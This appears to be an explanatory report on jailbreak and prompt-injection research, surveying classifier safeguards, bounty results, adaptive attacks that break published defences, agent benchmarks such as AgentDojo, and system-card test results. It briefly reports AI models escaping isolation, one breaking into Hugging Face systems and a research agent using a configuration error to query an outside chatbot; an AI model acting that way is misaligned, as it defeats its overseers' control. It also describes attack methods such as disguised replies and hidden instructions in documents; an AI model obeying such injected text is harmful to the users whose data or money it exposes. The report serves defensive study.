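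The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. The team built a second version with a longer list of harmless topics and classifiers based on a smaller model. It tested this version on synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons, including types of attack left out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

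These figures are weaker evidence than the red teaming because they come from a fixed set of prepared prompts. Human attackers had spent thousands of hours trying to break a version too strict to use, but the more practical version had been tested only on prepared prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic tested the method further with a public challenge in which anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

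The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them. The challenge was harder in another way, because a real attacker would have more than a week.

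The programmer Simon Willison criticised the goal of the earlier exercise. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the goal with a rough calculation. They imagine a weapon that takes many steps to make, and an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step and otherwise gets partial information. With ten steps, the chance of ten detailed answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that treating the steps as independent and equally difficult is a simplification. Willison's objection has some force, because an attacker who is missing three answers might find them in a textbook or get them from a less protected model.

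### The 2026 successor

In the original design, the output classifier saw the reply without the question, so attackers could have the model disguise a reply so that it made sense only alongside the question. They could also get past the input classifier by scattering a request through harmless material. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how much such attacks reduce the model's performance. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A jailbreak that lowers performance this much is less useful to a criminal, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that lower it less.

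Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation before it. This took 50% more compute. To reduce the compute needed, they screened all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first classifier because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

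In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system then averages the two scores. The team compared all four designs, counting a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

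| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
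| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure. The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is much weaker, because it rests on a single serious jailbreak found in an estimated 1,736 hours. If the final system had been only as robust as the first, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The queries were not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The team also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. The count of zero for the two-stage design covers only the bounty programme. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

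Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The improvement in the table is smaller, from 0.073% to 0.05%, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final design.

Their most general finding is that a second layer helps most when it works differently from the first. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. On the red teamers' exchanges, the probe and a separate classifier gave less similar scores than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and took less compute.

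### Universal jailbreaks in release decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company not to release a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. It requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer rule it out.

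The policy asks for safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic interpreted this mainly as protection against universal jailbreaks. In its announcement, Anthropic stated that the measures did not aim to stop other jailbreaks or to keep the model from giving commonly available facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Behind them, Anthropic placed several slower protections:

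- more powerful classifiers that examine conversations afterwards, when speed no longer matters;
- a permanent bounty for universal jailbreaks;
- searches of public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer;
- repairs within days or weeks, in which a language model generates many variants of a new jailbreak and the classifier trains on them.

Vetted organisations doing legitimate research could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

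Before the release, Anthropic ran a bounty with these classifiers on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic says that this and other red teaming revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it was able to fix them. In research on image classifiers, one successful attack within the threat model was enough to refute a defence. Under ASL-3, a successful attack leads to a repair, and the decision to release depends on how hard such attacks are to find and how quickly the company can respond. This approach is more realistic for a product that its owner can update, but it leaves much more to the judgement of Anthropic, which wrote the standard, arranged the tests and decided that it had passed.

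OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly says that the company will not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) said that upcoming models would probably reach this level, and described safeguards much like Anthropic's. The company trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests and to withhold step-by-step detail on research that could be used for good or harm. Filters block suspicious replies and pass them to automated and human reviewers, who can suspend accounts and in extreme cases notify the police.

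OpenAI also tried to solve a problem from Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study, in which attackers could not tell whether a dangerous answer was correct. Few people know both biology and how to attack a model, so OpenAI put skilled red teamers and biologists together in teams for its most demanding tests. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI describes as the first model it treated as High capability in biology. It then offered a bounty much like Anthropic's, $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

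The companies still sought very high reliability. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI executive says that the company essentially needs "near perfection". The executive was referring to the whole system, including the people who must quickly catch whatever the automatic detection misses.

In September 2026, OpenAI applied the same framework to cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra was the first to reach "Critical" capability in this area and needed stronger safeguards. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The reasoning behind the focus on universal jailbreaks seems less reassuring here, because an attacker might need only one successful request to set a capable agent to work, whereas a novice who wants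 a biological weapon has to ask many questions.

### OpenAI's account of layered protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, isolation from other systems, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. By then OpenAI also had to guard against its own models, after one escaped an isolated test environment in July and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that each model must now pass one safety review before employees can use it in their work and another before public release. OpenAI had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

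The importance of each layer changes between training and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, because it does not yet trust a new model's alignment to prevent harm. Isolation is no longer possible after public release, so OpenAI then depends on alignment, classifiers, and investigators who look for misuse across several accounts, which a classifier reading one conversation cannot detect. It also offers some capabilities only to vetted specialists.

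On 20 September 2026, a research agent used a configuration error to get around its isolation and send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring, another layer of safeguards, detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

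### Reasoning time as a defence

Another idea was to let the model reason for longer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can adjust how much computation they use to do so. In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba, who had helped make adversarial examples famous in 2013, and his colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack.

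The team gave the models more time, without training them against any of the attacks, and many kinds of attack became less successful. In some cases they almost never worked. This was striking because robustness to one attack had seldom carried over to another. The clearest gains came on tasks with a definite right answer, such as arithmetic problems in which the attacker tried to make the model give a wrong number.

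Extra reasoning time did not bring the same steady improvement against requests for harmful information. The rules about what a model may say are often ambiguous, so an attacker can look for a wording that they seem to permit, and the model may accept it even after long reasoning. The team also found attacks that targeted the reasoning itself, some by persuading the model to think less and others by drawing it into long, useless reasoning. Extra time therefore helps a model apply a clear rule, but it cannot resolve ambiguity in the rule itself. Every answer that uses extra time also costs more to produce.

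### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has attacked models from most of the leading companies. Xander Davies, who works on its safeguards testing, reported in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team had found a way past the safeguards of every model it had tried to test. But the work was taking longer. Breaking one model took about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

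These figures depend on who the attackers are, as Redwood Research's attack times did in 2022, and Davies calls time a rough measure. He chose the two models to illustrate a change, so the roughly fortyfold increase is not an industry average.

A company's effort on safeguards seems to matter far more than its model's capability. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan AI, models with higher scores on a difficult science test were only slightly harder to attack. Davies attributes the larger gains to separate classifiers and training aimed at particular kinds of misuse. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that refusal training alone stopped very few of its red teamers' queries.

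Protection also varies with the type of request and the model. On a single model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. This helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards in a system card while users post successful jailbreaks of the same model within days. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies saw much less progress on models whose parameters anyone can download, because an attacker can remove the safeguards.

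Expert attackers may also work much faster than bounty hunters. The people who found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's older classifiers reported spending 27 hours on average. The institute's figure of five to seven hours is for other systems, so the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of what a specialist team could do.

Davies expected attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improved, and in February 2026 his own team described one such attack. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker needs to see only whether the classifier blocked each message, not its parameters or scores. The search triggers many blocks before it succeeds, so the team recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many messages.

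### Robustness researchers inside the companies

Many of the people who had built or broken the image defences now worked for AI companies or tested their models. Aleksander Mądry, whose team developed the leading form of adversarial training, was OpenAI's head of preparedness by December 2023. That month he told Axios that the field needed "to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). Nicholas Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. Ethan Perez, who had led DeepMind's study of automated red teaming, helped supervise both of Anthropic's classifier papers.

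Others founded organisations that test models. Zico Kolter and Andy Zou, who had applied gradient search to chatbots, co-founded Gray Swan AI. Adam Gleave, who helped to defeat the superhuman Go programs, co-founded the non-profit FAR.AI. Anthropic thanks Gray Swan, FAR.AI and the UK institute for attacking various versions of its classifiers.

These moves gave companies experienced attackers and gave the attackers access to the systems that mattered. Nobody outside Anthropic could rebuild its classifiers, because Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security reasons. The 2019 checklist recommended re-testing from published code. Outsiders therefore cannot do this with a commercial safeguard and must rely on access that the company grants, often on its terms.

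This creates conflicts of interest. A testing firm that wants further contracts has a reason not to embarrass its customers, and Gray Swan also sells defences. Two of the researchers credited on Anthropic's first classifier paper worked for Haize Labs, which had also attacked prototypes of the system. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees decisions about whether safeguards are good enough for release. At the time, he had a stake in a firm that tests such safeguards. None of this is evidence that anyone softened a finding, but readers of a favourable result cannot easily rule out that someone did.

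A government institute needs the companies' cooperation, though not their money. Davies' team reports the flaws it finds and helps companies fix them, and in his talk he did not name the models that took 10 minutes or seven hours to jailbreak. This confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to share unreleased systems, but it also keeps customers from learning which company has the weaker safeguards.

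Bounties reduce one of these conflicts because they pay people to break a defence, but the company still chooses the questions, the standard for success and how much to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The published protocols include sections on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI evidently thinks the movement of people between testers and developers needs rules.

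## Adaptive testing and prompt injection against AI agents, from 2023

Prompt injection can turn an AI agent against a user who has done nothing wrong, whereas a jailbreak needs a user who wants a forbidden answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a programmer's files, which it uses step by step to carry out a task. If the agent follows instructions that a third party has hidden in material it reads, it may forward private messages or make a payment with the user's authority. One success can be enough for the attacker, who does not have to pick a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

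In September 2022, Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which makes a database run an attacker's data as commands. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no such separation. As Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji explain in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the developer's instructions, the user's message and any document reach the model as a single sequence of text. The model has to work out from that text alone which parts to obey.

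In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach the model through material that an application retrieves. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and on their own test applications. Injected text could make the model extract information from the user or pass the injection on to other systems.

### AgentDojo

Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and colleagues built AgentDojo in 2024 to measure how often such attacks work. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting also has its own attacker goals, such as sending the user's money to the attacker, for a total of 27. AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which makes 629 test cases. The bank's 16 tasks and nine goals, for example, make 144 of them.

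After each AgentDojo run, a program inspects the simulated environment to see whether the money has moved or the message has gone out. A second check tests whether the agent completed the user's task, which exposes any defence that works by making the agent useless. Neither check needs a language model as judge, so AgentDojo avoids the judging errors found in jailbreak benchmarks. However, this approach makes the tests less realistic. Rando and colleagues note that such environments are simulated and that adding new tasks to them takes a lot of work.

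AgentDojo was meant for trying new attacks, but it also came with a static set of ready-made ones, which took much less work to run. The MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% attack success rate on this set against its model, which was trained to resist prompt injection.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, a team of 14 researchers including Nicholas Carlini and Tramèr re-tested MetaSecAlign and eleven other defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), they criticised designers for testing language-model defences with old attack prompts or with general-purpose search programs given little computing power, which they considered worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

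Their own attacks shared one loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the results, keeps the most promising and uses them to produce the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- gradient search, which needs the model's parameters;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the best attempts so far;
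- an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to work. None of these methods was fundamentally new. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
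| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful replies | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the model's internal state during harmful replies | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
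| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text makes a model forget a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The gap between static and adaptive attacks is clearest for the two simplest prompting defences. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

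MELON, a more ingenious defence, records the agent's actions, then runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it must have come from the tools' output. But the search found injections that worked only in the first run, and it found some of them by chance, without any information about how the defence worked.

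Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of the trained models by comparing them with image classifiers. Adversarial training made classifiers robust only when developers generated new attacks during training, as Mądry and colleagues did. A model trained on a prepared collection of attacks learns to resist those attacks but may still fail against new ones. The detectors failed because an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector together, a problem Carlini and Wagner had identified in 2017. Nasr's team still considers detectors useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

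People did even better than the programs. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favors the humans because it counts hundreds of people as a single attacker, but they also had less information about the systems they were attacking.

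The study shows that all twelve defences can be broken, but it gives much less evidence of how hard that is. The team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and its attacks on the detectors used their confidence scores, which a criminal usually could not see. It also followed each defence's own test procedure, so the results cannot be used to rank the defences. PIGuard's 71%, for example, does not make it the best of the twelve. A developer who wants to slow attackers down would also need to know how much effort and computing power each attack takes. The evidence against the designers' original claims is still strong. Most designers had reported attack success rates near zero, and the team checked its successful attacks by hand to make sure that they had not merely exploited the scoring.

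### Re-testing on a small budget

Eight months earlier, Schwinn and colleagues had predicted that re-tests like this would be rare. Outsiders had broken more than 50 published defences for image classifiers, but language models cost far more to run and the automated attacks on them were inefficient. The group therefore expected many researchers to lack the resources or incentive to check other people's work.

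The twelve-defence study only partly contradicts the prediction. Nine of its 14 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which have far more computing power than a university. Smaller groups have since managed with much less. Bayoumi and colleagues attacked models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory, using another small model to write the attacks and a laptop to judge the replies. They tested jailbreaks rather than injections, first with one fixed prompt per harmful request and then with an attacker allowed ten attempts. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

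| Defence | Fixed prompts | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Reminder of the safety rules | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Spotlighting, reminder and a check of the reply | 9.7% | 45.0% |

Unlike a fixed prompt, an adaptive attacker can try again and learn from the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues separated these two advantages by hiding the replies from the attacker on a sample of 100 requests. Against the strongest defence, the attacker still succeeded on 41 of them, so most of the increase on this model came from repeated attempts. The attacking model's weakness may partly explain this, since a better one could learn more from the replies.

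Repetition matters so much because small chances add up. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If attempts were independent, a 9.7% success rate per attempt would give an attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The measured figure was 45%, presumably because some requests are much harder than others and repeating them helps little. The success rate for single attempts can therefore greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker, but a calculation that assumes independence can overstate it.

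### Web agents and hidden destinations

In November 2026, a university team applied adaptive testing to web-browsing agents by placing pop-ups on copies of ten real websites (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*). The pop-ups looked like ordinary requests to sign in, prove that one is human or allow notifications, and the screenshot did not show where their buttons led. Pop-ups in earlier tests had openly stated the malicious instruction. An attack counted as a compromise only if the agent downloaded the file, typed something into the attacker's sign-in form or granted the permission. As in AgentDojo, compromises were identified from records of the agent's actions.

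The adaptive attacker knew roughly how the defence worked and could revise each pop-up over at most ten rounds. The team tested agents that receive only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

| Share of runs compromised | Page elements, fixed attack | Page elements, adaptive | Screenshots only, fixed attack | Screenshots only, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
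| No defence | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
| WARD-2B, a detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which adds examples to the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the averages of about 92%, but most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups. Several had reduced the success of openly malicious pop-ups to nearly zero, but a different kind of attack defeated them even before anyone tuned it to a particular defence.

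SnapGuard is the exception. Adaptive testing showed that it had seemed to work because the plain borders of the test pages happened to trigger its measure of image complexity, which produced nearly all its alarms. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had similarly relied on the blank borders in images of handwritten digits.

The team also retrained WARD-2B on its attack pages. The compromise rate fell to zero, but the detector now raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 38.9% for the other, up from 1.1% for both. The zero compromise rate is also weak evidence, because it was measured against the fixed attack. Under the rule that Athalye and colleagues set for repaired defences, the retrained detector needs to be tested against a new attack aimed at it.

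These rates probably do not carry over to the best commercial agents. The main experiments used an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the pop-ups succeeded against it about nine times in ten when it had no defense. The attacks also worked unchanged on two other open models. It is debatable whether they still count as prompt injection, because a convincing request to sign in contains no instruction that contradicts the user's task, and many people would click on it too.

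### Adaptive tests in system cards

Developers have partly caught up with this research in their own reports. Anthropic's February 2026 system card gave attack success rates by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single injection against an agent operating a computer's graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

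The Fable 5.1 card, published that September, cites the twelve-defence study and warns that static benchmarks can give false security. Two of its four tests nevertheless replay existing attacks. One uses 1,804 injections from public competitions run by the testing company Gray Swan, and the other uses attacks that red teamers developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In the first test, attackers had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted, because attackers had tailored their injections to the others.

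The remaining tests, of coding and computer use, rely on Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each scenario. For coding, Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the new one. The resulting attacker is unusually well fitted to the scenarios but has not adapted to the model under test, so it is closer to what image researchers call a transfer attack.

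Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The card reports results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios. The results here are for models that reason before answering and have no special protection against injection.

| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
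|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% in the first column to over 90% in the second, although the model and the scenarios were the same. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5 on the earlier figures and slightly less safe on the later ones. A customer who had compared the models on the earlier figures would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though those figures came from 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker much more capable than real ones, who do not know the exact scenario and risk detection when they keep trying. It still plans to use the stronger version as its main coding test.

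When Fable 5.1's safety classifiers flag possible misuse in cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers in its place. In the coding tests, the older model was Claude Opus 4.8, which handled about 95% of requests from the earlier attacker and 64% from the stronger one. Every successful coding attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 handled. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests from the earlier attacker and 2,826 from the stronger one, and obeyed none of the injections.

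Anthropic concludes that the fallback explains almost all of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the more robust models on the earlier test. This is plausible but less certain than it appears from the zeros. The classifiers decided which requests Fable 5.1 saw, so it may have received the milder attacks. Shade had also trained on earlier Claude models, which could have given it an advantage against Opus 4.8. The fallback accounted for less outside coding, where it was involved in 21 of 29 successful browser attacks, one of two on computer use, and one of five on the competition benchmark.

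Whatever the exact share, a safeguard against one danger had made the product more vulnerable to another. Testers found this only because they tested the complete system rather than Fable 5.1 alone.

Anthropic's products add two defences. Probes look for injected instructions in what a tool returns, and a classifier checks the actions that the agent is about to take. With both switched on, none of the attempts in the browser test succeeded, down from 2.64%. The probes alone reduced the stronger coding attacker's success against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios. The browser result is less informative because nobody had developed those attacks against the defences. Anthropic announced the model's successor in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

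Other developers have reported less demanding tests. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, the model scored nearly perfectly on two sets of known injections. OpenAI warned that both sets came from the same data as the model's training examples, so the scores did not show how it would handle new attacks. That month OpenAI also described using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser's agent. OpenAI evidently had an adaptive test, but the card's headline scores did not come from it. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 did include automated attacks that repeatedly rewrote an injection in response to the model's behaviour, to try to make an agent leak a user's private information.

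### Limiting what an injected agent can do

If no model reliably ignores injected instructions, a developer can try to prevent them from causing harm. In 2025, Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that takes this approach. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a regular supplier. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, gets the amount and pays the supplier. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. Text hidden in the invoice may make the second model return a false amount, but it cannot add a step to the program. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from, so a rule can forbid payments to an account number found in an email.

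On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Like the guarantee of randomized smoothing, CaMeL's guarantee applies to a system built around the model and holds no matter how easily the model itself is fooled.

The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, and someone has to write them. The design is also better suited to tasks that can be planned in advance. A web agent often has to look at a page before deciding what to click, so the page can influence the plan.

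In October 2025, Meta proposed a simpler restriction, under which unsupervised agents should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. This rule is easy to check, but it excludes much of what people want from an assistant that handles their email. Checking each action separately is more flexible but less dependable. DeAction, which does this, raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with one type of agent, and adaptive attackers still compromised most of its runs.

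### Whether the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues, who again include Carlini and Tramèr, argue that research on attacks and defences for language models is making no progress. They start from small perturbations to the inputs of image classifiers, a toy problem with a clear goal, a fixed bound, a gradient to follow and an obvious measure of success. After ten years, that problem remains largely unsolved. Language models lack all four advantages, so their problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and the researchers see little reason to expect the field to solve them.

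They trace the same difficulties through six areas of research. For example, some developers want to release models that stay safe even when others retrain them. The attacker can then change the model's parameters as well as its input, so a tester has many more ways to set up an attack badly.

The argument's starting point is somewhat too gloomy, since the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did rise, though slowly, from 44% to about 74% in seven years. The argument also fits prompt injection less well than jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues list defining success among the difficulties of prompt injection, but they acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear and directly measurable, as it is in AgentDojo. The other difficulties remain. There is no limit on what an attacker may write, and defenders mostly train on attacks they already know.

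The paper discusses four opposing views. The first is that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally turned to real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked in 2018. An agent that leaks private files is certainly a more realistic concern than an invisibly altered photograph, but being important does not make a problem measurable. Rando and colleagues accept attacks on loosely defined problems when the danger is immediate, but want research aimed at understanding to use narrow, well-defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues suggest one example, a model trained to reveal a key only in response to a secret input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists, so failing to find one shows a fault in the search.

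Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker can split a request for bomb-making instructions into innocent questions. They are replying to some researchers who think preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a model must never give such instructions in any context. That reasoning has a simpler problem when applied to agents, because no action is forbidden in every context. For example, an agent should send an email if the user asked for it, but not if the instruction came from a web page.

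Others hold that layers of safeguards can make failures rare enough. The results with Anthropic's probes and action checks partly support this view. Rando and colleagues worry that outsiders cannot properly test complicated, secret systems. The fallback to Opus 4.8 supports their concern, since few outsiders could have traced the successful attacks to a different model. Their objection applies less to CaMeL, whose designers published how it works and what it guarantees.

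Rando and colleagues argue that models have become harder to attack in the average case but hardly any harder in the worst case, and the Fable 5.1 card supports this. On the earlier Shade test of computer use, the attacker broke six of 14 scenarios with Fable 5 and two with Fable 5.1. In coding, a better-trained attacker broke nearly every scenario on every model. The title of their paper still overstates the case, because published tests now reveal weaknesses that static attack sets would have hidden, and designs like CaMeL offer protection that does not depend on the model's judgement. There is much less evidence that models themselves have learned to resist a determined attacker.

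## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks, 2026

In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to bar foreign users from Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic later accepted that researchers had bypassed one of the model's safeguards, but considered the result almost harmless. The government and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and by the end of the month CNAS and Anthropic had each proposed one.

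### Release and withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to the public, so Anthropic relied on refusal training, classifiers and monitoring to keep users from using its hacking skills. In the month before the release, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

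Red teamers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though the company expected that somebody eventually would. CNAS, citing the model's release documents, reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Both accounts can be true if this jailbreak worked on only some kinds of request, but CNAS's account makes the safeguards sound much less secure.

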